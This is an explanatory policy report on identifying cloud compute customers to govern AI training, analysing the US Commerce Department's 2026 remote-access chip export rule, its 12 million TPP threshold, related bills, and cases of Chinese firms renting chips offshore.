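# What identifying cloud compute customers would let governments do about AI

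## What a compute provider can know about who trains a model

Customer identification rules for cloud computing would require compute providers (companies that rent out the use of AI chips they own or operate) to establish who their customers are, who owns those customers and how much computing each one uses. Most such rules are still only proposals, but banks have had a similar duty, called know-your-customer (KYC), for decades. Governments and researchers want the records for six purposes: enforcing export controls on chips, getting early notice of large training runs, checking what AI developers report about themselves, tracing a harmful model to its maker, withholding computing from developers who break rules, and verifying international limits on training. All six depend on what a provider can find out. Some of this information is already on the invoice, but the provider could learn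 some of it only by reading the customer's code.

### From the chip to the developer

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers. A training program runs a batch of text or other data through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. It repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of chips at once. The chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explained that this is why training a large system with the technology of the time required chips in the same place. Compute is the processing work that chips do, or their capacity to do it. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP.

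Building a data centre on this scale costs so much that many developers rent. The relevant kind of rental is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer gets raw computing capacity and runs whatever software it chooses. The developer signs a contract for a number of chips over a period. The provider gives the developer's engineers remote access to the machines, and they install their software, copy in their data and start the training run. The provider meters the machines and bills by the chip-hour, which is one AI chip rented for one hour. When the run ends, the developer copies out the finished model or leaves it on rented machines to serve users.

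The company that signs a contract for cloud compute may not be the one that uses it to train a model. In a hypothetical case, a leasing firm owns 4,000 chips and a data-centre firm operates them. The data-centre firm rents them to a reseller, which rents them on to a small company registered in Singapore. That company belongs to an AI developer in a third country. The developer is the beneficial owner, meaning the person or company that ultimately owns or controls a customer.

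In this chain, the data-centre firm can see how hard each machine is working, but its invoices name only the reseller. The reseller has the Singapore company's name and bank details but may be unable to monitor the machines. As long as the bills are paid, neither has much commercial reason to ask about the developer. A law that places a duty on "the provider" must therefore specify which company it means and require that the customer's name and the usage data be combined.

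A developer that trains on its own chips leaves no customer record. Heim and colleagues name Meta as a company that mostly supplies its own computing, and they would apply the same rules to such companies so that a developer could not avoid them by labelling its use internal. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had suggested the same extension and left it for further research. The extension would close the legal gap, but the evidence would be weaker, because the company would be reporting on itself and no second firm would have billing records to check the report against.

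### Five levels of knowledge

The information a provider might learn about a rented training run falls into five levels. Each is harder to establish than the one above it, except the quantity of compute, which is easier to establish than ownership.

| Level | Where the information comes from | How a customer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the account holder | Billing records hold part of it; verifying it is extra work | False or borrowed details |
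| Ownership | The provider has to ask, then check | Shell companies and stand-in owners |
| Quantity of compute | Billing records hold it | Splitting work among accounts or providers |
| Type of job | Machine data that providers keep for maintenance, plus a declaration they would have to ask for | Disguising the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Content of the job | Inspection of the customer's code and data, or a technical proof from the customer | Refusing access, which is the normal state of affairs |

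In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked what data cloud companies collect before they open an account. Respondents described no uniform set, though providers normally require an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs US export controls. Many providers hold much more. Heim and colleagues used privacy policies and conversations with providers to compile a list that includes phone numbers, government identity documents, tax identifiers, bank details, and the internet addresses and devices from which users log in. They add that customers can fake much of this.

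A provider may also have a customer's name without having verified it. Egan and Heim wrote that in 2023 no US rule required cloud providers to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI computing. A cleared payment shows only that someone could pay. This weakness probably matters more for small accounts, such as one a hacker rents for a week, than for large training runs. A provider that commits thousands of chips to one customer for months will want a contract it can enforce in court, so it will know the customer's legal name, though it may still not know who controls the customer.

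Billing records don't show who owns a customer company. Egan and Heim suggest that a provider could ask for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. They expect most companies to have these documents ready because their banks have already required them. That is likely true of honest companies, but Egan and Heim also report that the US Treasury's financial-crime unit has had trouble with shell companies, which exist on paper to hide who is behind them. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider facing a rich and determined impostor may have to commission an intelligence report on the owners, as banks do for their riskiest clients.

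What a provider learns about a customer's owners depends as much on the definition of "beneficial owner" as on how carefully the provider checks. The 2024 proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted any individual who exercises substantial control over a customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. Five investors with 20 per cent each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so whether any of them counted would depend on the meaning of "substantial control", a phrase on which BIS asked for comments. The definition also covers only individuals, whereas export controls often depend on companies. A provider could identify every individual with a quarter of the shares and still not know where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips depends on that location. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to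 Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of a foreign data centre's ownership checks to establish it.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

Quantity is where providers' records are strongest. They meter chips in order to charge for them, and Heim and colleagues judge it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the billing data. The provider therefore knows which chips a customer had, how many, and for how long. Turning that into FLOP takes one multiplication:

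FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It is always below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format long standard for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs 989 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, in an hour.

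Two compute thresholds, amounts of compute above which a legal duty applies, recur in AI law: 10^26 FLOP in the US order of 2023 and 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or roughly 29,000 chips running for 100 days, and would cost about $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, or roughly 2,900 chips for 100 days, and would cost about $14 million. A chip with twice the H100's peak performance would need half as many hours at the same utilisation, so a threshold set in chip-hours would go out of date with each generation of hardware.

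The weak point in the formula is utilisation, which the invoice does not show, so a provider has to measure or assume it. The result also depends on the peak speed used for the chip. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 FLOP would require around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the same period and utilisation give about 38,000 chips. Their figure fits a peak nearer 630 trillion. Both calculations are plausible, since a chip's usable peak depends on the model variant and the number format. But for identical rentals, one careful provider could report a total more than 50 per cent higher than another's. A regulator that writes a threshold in FLOP would do well to publish the peak speeds and default utilisation to use with it.

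Billing data can rule customers out without an estimate of their utilisation. Even at 100 per cent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes 28 million H100-hours in the 16-bit format, or about 14 million in the faster 8-bit format. A customer that rented fewer hours cannot have done the whole run on those chips. This check can clear nearly every customer and leave a short list to examine more closely.

For the customers on that list, a provider can replace the assumption with measurement. Chips contain counters that log the instructions they carry out. Traffic to and from a chip's memory, and between machines, also indicates how much work was done. Electricity use is a less precise indicator because power does not rise in proportion to speed. Heim and colleagues found that some providers already collect such machine-level data. They propose that providers track the rate of use as well as the total,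 because a developer could start training a model at one provider and finish at another, keeping the total at each below the threshold. The rate at which the developer used chip-hours would still look like that of a very large run.

Even a perfect count of the compute a customer used gives only an upper limit on the size of any single job, because the customer may have used it for one training run, ten smaller ones, or answering questions from millions of users.

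### What kind of job, and what is in it

To get below that ceiling, a provider has to distinguish training from other work. Egan and Heim propose that providers collect a short statement of purpose from each large customer. They concede that such statements are hard to verify, since training a model and running a finished one for users both take enormous amounts of computing.

A provider can get some clues about a customer's workload from how its machines are used. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier-scale training run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips, keep them almost evenly busy, produce regular patterns of traffic between machines, and exchange little data with the internet. According to their six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, providers often already collect this kind of data to tune their services. The researchers outline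 a procedure in which a provider lists the few hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model, gathers examples of known jobs on each, and uses them to derive rules or train a classifier. When a customer takes one of those set-ups, the provider verifies the customer's identity, collects a declaration, compares it with the classification, and follows up if the two disagree or the classification is uncertain.

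The best evidence Heim and colleagues cite on how well classifiers would work comes from a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT, where they told apart ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Spotting a large training run is a different task. Heim and colleagues also caution that such research typically covered only a few hardware set-ups and scales, that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, and that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high. If a provider hosted 1,000 large jobs in a year, of which 20 were reportable training runs, a classifier that erred 5 per cent of the time in each direction would catch 19 of the 20. It would also flag 49 jobs that were not reportable, so about seven in ten flags would be wrong. That many false flags would be tolerable if a flag led to a phone call, but much less so if it went straight to a regulator.

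Training methods have also changed. The signature that Heim and colleagues describe belongs to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a vast body of data. They claim only that it is feasible to identify large-scale pre-training and large-scale use of finished models. Developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing attempts involves the same work as serving users, so a job that alternates between producing attempts and learning from them will look less like either pre-training or ordinary use, even when the customer isn't trying to hide anything. A customer who is trying to hide a job can change its traffic and timing, though this would probably slow it down.

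Providers build their services so that they normally cannot inspect the content of a customer's job, including the code, the training data, the settings, and whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Egan and Heim point to "confidential" computing products that make it technically impossible for the provider to look. Heim and colleagues call routine access to customers' code and data unacceptable, and hope instead to use the same technology to verify specific claims about a job. Chips such as the H100 include a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that can certify what code ran inside it without exposing the rest. A developer could then prove a single fact, such as that it ran a given test, and keep everything else secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this in commercial service, and the method Heim and colleagues cite for checking training data still required the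 developer to share sensitive material.

### How the idea entered US policy

The first official plan to identify cloud customers was meant to combat hacking and had nothing to do with training AI. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, on malicious cyber activity. It targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators arrive, sometimes renting through foreign resellers who keep no record of identity. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department asked for views that September and received 21 comments. Some commenters predicted the rules would fail because capable hackers would evade identity checks.

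In 2023, Egan and Heim applied the idea of identifying cloud customers to AI, building on earlier suggestions from Microsoft and other researchers. Identification would apply only above a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at the level of models such as GPT-4 so that it would cover only a handful of customers. It would apply to domestic developers as well as foreign ones. Their main argument was that a provider can cut off a rented chip at any moment, whereas an exporter can neither recall a chip nor control its use once it leaves the country. They preferred identification to a ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would send business to foreign rivals. They acknowledged that the scheme would miss some models that had needed little compute but already raised concerns about biochemical weapons.

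The history of bank reporting offers a warning about enforcing similar rules for compute providers. US banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators did not enforce the rule, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but so did evasion, as customers split their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

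President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require US providers to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber use. Providers would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers. In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule to carry out both this order and the 2021 order. The rule would require providers to identify and keep records on all foreign customers, and to report training by a few of them. It treated US resellers as providers but left out the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, after commenters argued that covering them would exceed the 2021 order.

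The proposal and the researchers' scheme thus cover very different people. The proposal covers a foreign student who rents one server but not an American company that trains the largest model in the world. That makes sense for a rule against foreign hackers, but it is poorly suited to most of the uses AI researchers had in mind.

In 2024, while the proposal was open, Heim and colleagues described a wider role for compute providers, with four functions. As securers, providers protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store information on customers and usage, and release it when the law requires. As verifiers, they go further and check identities, jobs and developers' claims. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. The paper rates record keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible with existing tools. It considers security adequate against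 opportunists but inadequate against state-backed hackers, and it finds that providers cannot yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction behind the training reports, on 20 January 2025. His own 2021 order stayed in place, so the Commerce Department could still finish the identification half of its proposed rule, but there is no sign that it has. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, though its summary is based on a copy from March 2025. BIS has meanwhile sought some of the same information through licences for the chips themselves, under a remote access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting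 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

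## Screening customers to enforce chip export controls

US export controls long treated buying an AI chip differently from renting one. In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China, and it normally refused to grant one. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the requirement to sales in any country if the chips were "to or for" certain companies. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes these as companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, which include China, Russia and Iran, form Country Group D:5 in the export rules. This section calls any business that meets this test a "restricted-country company".

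After that change, a Chinese company could no longer take delivery of the chips through a Malaysian subsidiary, but it was much less clear whether it could rent them from a Malaysian data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), older BIS guidance had left providing computing capacity outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose up the list of importers of advanced American AI chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies built data centres in the region to supply computing to China, though smugglers probably took some of the chips there as well.

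BIS left most of this trade unrestricted in May 2025. It announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license chip exports to most of the world. It also said in a policy statement that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use its chips to train an AI model for a company from a restricted country, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Data centres can seldom know a model's eventual use, because their records don't show it.

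On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule that depends mainly on ownership and quantity instead. "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect three days later as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects public comments until 19 January 2027. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that the Commerce Department's stated aim was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. BIS added that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, as *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) also reported. WilmerHale's lawyers take this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

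### Twelve million TPP

The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to certain foreign data centres. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP".

TPP, short for total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's speed. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100 in the 16-bit format, that is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, and the result is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. BIS did not translate its threshold into hardware, but National Law Review did:

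| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

A compliance officer can apply this measure without estimating utilisation, and it adjusts for faster chips. But BIS uses a chip's highest score across number formats, so one chip can have a higher TPP than another without training models any faster. The B300's TPP is 50% higher than the B200's because of its speed on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mostly for running finished models.

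The new threshold is lower than the allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s, without a licence. However, the new threshold applies to access by restricted-country companies rather than to imports. A foreign data centre could therefore hold 50,000 H100s without crossing it, provided that those companies together rented no more than 757.

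Even so, 757 H100s are enough to train a serious model. Renting them for a year would cost about $13 million, and at 40 per cent utilisation they would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the threshold in the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified for export. A company with 757 H100s could get that many hours in five months. The 757-chip threshold therefore does little to stop a Chinese developer from repeating the training runs of 2024. It hinders attempts to match the largest runs of 2026 far more, because those need many times as many chips.

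The threshold also measures capacity without counting rental time, so a customer who exceeds it can use far less compute than one who stays under it. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold more than six times over but uses only 120,000 chip-hours, while a company that rents 757 H100s for a year stays under it and uses 6.6 million. If BIS wanted to limit how much training restricted-country companies can do, it would need a second threshold, measured in chip-hours.

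### Linked data centres

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", sites that pool their resources or share workloads, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. The link can be digital as well as physical, so two buildings in different cities count as one if the operator's software treats them as one.

This is harder to apply to a customer who splits its business among unrelated operators. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten companies. Each company would record about 11 million TPP, which is under the threshold, yet the developer would have 7,000 chips. If it used its own software to train one model across all ten sites, the chips might well count as linked, but none of the operators could tell. Training across distant sites is slow, but the developer could avoid the slowdown by running a separate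 experiment at each site or by using all ten to serve a finished model to its users.

In such cases, BIS can inform a company that particular shipments need a licence because they might end up in restricted use, whatever the company's own records show. To use that power well, BIS would have to know the customer's total, which it could get only by combining records from all ten operators. The rule creates no central register where BIS could combine them.

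### The seller checks the customer's customer

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and in export law "knowledge" includes awareness that a restricted use is highly probable. A supplier could once have protected itself by not asking, but a note to section 744.24 now requires it to obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to give that information to BIS. If the data centre refuses, or cannot supply enough information to verify compliance, that is a red flag that "presumptively" gives the supplier knowledge of a restricted use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt before it ships, or apply for a licence.

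A customer is a restricted-country company only if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country, but the note also requires the data centre to find out whether such persons have any "direct or indirect ownership or control" of the customer. Lawyers at Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), read this as an expansive approach that considers control as well as ownership. BIS's reason is that a Chinese group could otherwise spin off its Singapore subsidiary, sell most of the shares to friendly investors and keep directing it. But the note is unclear about what a supplier should do if a Chinese fund holds 10 per cent of an independent Singapore start-up. The start-up isn't a restricted-country company, yet the data centre should record the fund's stake, and the supplier has to decide what it means.

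The word "for" in the rule is harder to apply. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's explanation extends the rule to a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains models for a company from a restricted country, helps to train them, or provides that company with models. A data centre therefore has to know who its customers' own customers are.

An example shows how much can depend on these definitions. A data centre in Norway wants to buy 2,000 H100s from a server maker. It already has three customers with some connection to China:

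- The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 500 H100s to train language models.
- A Norwegian AI company rents 400 and sells its models to a firm in Shanghai.
- A Chinese online retailer rents 600 to recommend products to shoppers.

The Singapore subsidiary accounts for 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the Norwegian company's chips also count, the total is 14.2 million and the server maker needs a licence. Whether they count depends on a contract between the Norwegian company and the firm in Shanghai. Neither the server maker nor the data centre has signed that contract, and the Norwegian company may regard it as a trade secret.

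It is also unclear whether the retailer's 600 chips count toward the total. The rule has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Holland & Knight describe the exception as covering computing provided exclusively for such systems, in which case the retailer's chips would not count. WilmerHale describe it as applying when the data centre provides computing only for such a system, which suggests that the exception is lost once another restricted-country company at the same site does other work. The retailer's chips and the Singapore subsidiary's would then add up to 17.4 million TPP. BIS could resolve this with one sentence in the final rule.

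The exception makes commercial sense, because online shops and social media companies use many chips for recommendations, which pose little obvious military risk. It is also the hardest part of the rule to check. The definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, so the provider must know what kind of job the customer is running, but it normally cannot look inside the job. A retailer could run recommendations during the day and train a language model at night without its invoices looking any different. At the least, BIS could make the exception depend on the machine-level monitoring that some providers already do, and require providers to follow up when a customer's usage pattern changes.

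BIS had already used customer screening as a licence condition. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed some chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient ran rigorous checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. The November rule extends screening to data centres around the world and makes their suppliers responsible for ensuring the checks happen.

Chip suppliers can get answers from foreign data centre operators that might ignore a request from the US government, because few companies make advanced AI chips and nearly every data centre will want more of them. But suppliers want to make the sale, and they have no billing records of their own to check the answers against. They also see the answers only at the time of purchase, so a data centre could answer truthfully and sign a large Chinese customer a few months later.

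The rule also makes the operator liable for later changes in use. If a data centre starts to use installed chips for restricted customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the foreign country, and the operator needs its own licence. The supplier must warn the buyer of this in advance. WilmerHale note that the duty applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and that data centres run by US companies are not exempt. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement. US rules normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but not when someone in the chain knows of the restricted use.

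Separately, the rule requires a licence for almost all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month on the chips, their quantity and TPP, the parties and their ultimate parents, and any further end users. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) traces that requirement to a separate rule of July 2026, under which BIS presumes it will approve applications. The exemption applies only to the destination licence, so an American cloud company that uses it to bring chips into Malaysia still needs a licence under section 744.24 if it rents 758 H100s there to a Chinese developer.

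### Existing contracts and the 50 per cent test

Many data centres already had Chinese customers when the rule appeared. Data centres that provided these customers with a "significant volume" of computing have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The rule does not define "significant", but A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP. Operators must have the licence by the deadline, so one that applies in January depends on how quickly BIS decides. BIS will decide case by case, a softer standard than the presumption of denial for most direct sales to China, which lets BIS allow some rentals that it can monitor and later end.

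Some operators may hesitate to apply for a licence because doing so could reveal past violations. The October 2023 controls covered chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. Alongside the rule, BIS said it holds that this phrase has always covered a restricted-country company that was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, which it defines as using more than 50 per cent of the total computing. It advises companies to disclose past violations voluntarily. An operator whose largest customer is Chinese would therefore give BIS evidence of a possible three-year violation by applying.

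The 50 per cent test and the new threshold catch different data centres. If each data centre below has only one restricted-country customer and uses only H100s, they apply as follows:

| Chips in the data centre | Chips the Chinese company rents | Over 50 per cent? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 (6.3 million TPP) | No | No |
| 1,000 | 600 (9.5 million TPP) | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 4,000 (63 million TPP) | No | Yes |
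| 10,000 | 6,000 (95 million TPP) | Yes | Yes |

The older test makes little sense as a limit on Chinese computing power, because it restricts 600 chips in a small data centre but permits 4,000 in a large one. It is easier to defend as a test of whom a data centre serves, since a site that does most of its work for one Chinese company looks much like a site that company bought. But BIS refers to a single entity as the primary user, so two unrelated Chinese companies each using 40 per cent of a site might both escape the restriction. Nvidia apparently chose a stricter reading. It told data-centre operators in early November that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

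BIS's claim that the rule already covered past conduct is the weakest part of the package. The phrase "for an entity" can mean what BIS says it means, since someone may buy chips on another company's behalf. But older guidance had told the industry that providing computing was not an export, and a regional market grew up without BIS publicly saying it was illegal. A regulator that wants to punish companies for past conduct normally has to show that they could have known the rule. Companies that built a data centre for one Chinese customer, with that customer's money, are most at risk, while those that rented out spare capacity have a much better defence.

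### Chips inside the United States

Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover a chip shipped from a US warehouse to a data centre in Virginia. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not by its terms cover computing rented from a facility in the United States. The new rule would therefore not stop a Chinese developer that loses access to its 5,000 chips in Malaysia from renting 5,000 in Virginia.

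There are reasons to treat data centres in Virginia and Norway differently. American courts and agencies have direct power over a data centre in Virginia. They can demand its records and order it to cut off a customer the same day. The rental income also goes to a company in the United States. Egan and Heim gave similar reasons for identifying Chinese customers rather than banning them, but their approach works only if someone actually identifies the customer. A rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would require US providers to do this, but BIS has not finalized it. For now, data centres in Norway therefore face ownership checks that no comparable rule imposes in Virginia.

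If the purpose is to deny Chinese developers the computing power itself, the exclusion is hard to justify. A model trained in Virginia is as useful to its owner as one trained in Malaysia, and the developer can download it when training ends. The exclusion may also push business towards American data centres for reasons unrelated to security.

The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 House bill sponsored by Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). That could help a provider that already suspects a customer but worries about breaching its confidence. It would do little about a provider that never checked who owned the customer, because that provider would have nothing to report.

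### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing power is none of these in any ordinary sense, which raises the question of what section 744.24 regulates.

The argument most favourable to BIS is that it is regulating chips. BIS has long blocked goods from going to buyers who would use them in particular ways, and on this argument, serving certain customers is a use. If a data centre later takes on those customers, it changes how the chips are used, and BIS's definition of a transfer already includes a change of use. The older guidance can still stand because it concerned the cloud customer, who receives no goods, whereas BIS can attach conditions to the chips the data centre received.

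WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority because it reaches a service that foreign companies provide from chips they already own. The firm also notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency believed it needed a change in the law. The bill would add remote access to the activities BIS can control, and Congress has described it as an expansion of the 2018 act.

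The argument for BIS is strong when a supplier is about to ship a new chip, but much weaker when a Malaysian company installed the chip in 2024 and has rented it to the same Chinese customer ever since. That chip has not been shipped anywhere since it was installed, and its use has not changed. The 90-day deadline applies to exactly this situation, and WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

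A court may not decide the matter soon. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for challenging an agency's rules, so a test is likely to come only when BIS tries to penalise an operator. Most operators will not want to be the test case, because they need BIS's goodwill and more Nvidia chips. The legal doubt will probably affect everyday compliance less than it affects the cases BIS most wants to win, those against foreign operators that ignored the agency.

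### Remote access in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to regulate remote access in future rules. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. Under the Act, BIS could regulate rentals directly and put the duty on the compute provider, which holds the customer and billing records, instead of working through the company that sold it the chips. BIS could also write a rule for data centres in the United States.

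The main objection to the bill is that it would leave too much to BIS. Export controls cover a wide range of goods and software, and a general power over remote access could extend well beyond training AI models. A foreign bank or university choosing a cloud provider would have to trust BIS to use that power narrowly, and might prefer a provider with no American hardware. Congress could meet much of this objection by limiting the power to advanced AI chips and to uses above a set amount of computing. The bill would also do little to support BIS's claims about past conduct, because an operator accused of breaking the 2023 rule could argue that Congress would not have needed to grant a power BIS already had.

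A different bill, the AI Overwatch Act, has made the most recent progress in the Senate. It would mainly block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips to China for at least 18 months. The bill gained momentum in November from the scandal over Nvidia's relations with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for export violations (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The White House had added provisions on Chinese access to chips through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, had agreed to include it in the annual defence package.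 Congress still has to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

If it does, BIS may have a firmer basis for at least part of its November rule. But the provisions that Eastland describes concern overseas data centres, so the gap for chips inside the United States would remain. The defence package is also due to include the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track the location or inventory of exported chips. Tracking helps against smugglers but doesn't show who is using a chip remotely, such as engineers in Shenzhen using an H100 that never leaves Malaysia.

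Opponents argue that further controls will drive customers away from American technology. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares them with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He voted for that law and says it led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He also points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case is a fair warning that data centre operators in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil may come to see American chips as a legal risk. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence against limits on rental, because Huawei's sales grew while Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad with little interference. Access to those rentals evidently did not stop them from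 buying Chinese chips.

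## How restricted companies have rented chips, and what screening would catch

Until November 2026, Chinese AI companies had little reason to hide that they were renting American chips abroad. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that they typically leased capacity from data centres owned and run by non-Chinese companies. One Singapore operator called the business "all legally compliant". People with direct knowledge said Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were training their latest language models this way in Southeast Asia. Offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the US restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

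Screening would immediately identify a restricted company that signed the rental contract in its own name. In other rentals, a different company signed, and the provider could find the real customer only by asking for a reseller's client list or tracing a chain of owners. The known cases probably overrepresent customers that are easy to identify, because reporters found them through public filings and insiders and would have missed customers that hid well.

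### Rentals in the customer's own name

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, agreed in 2026 to lease about 100,000 advanced chips for five years at several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the *Financial Times*. *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed the report and noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it. The estimated price of $7 billion comes to about $1.60 per chip-hour. That is low for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Tom's Hardware) suggested that it better fits the older generation that includes the H100. The *Financial Times* described such leases as legal at the time.

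ByteDance's project in Malaysia was still a plan when it became public. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Nvidia systems containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips. Aolani was buying the systems from Aivres, a Californian server maker, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion.

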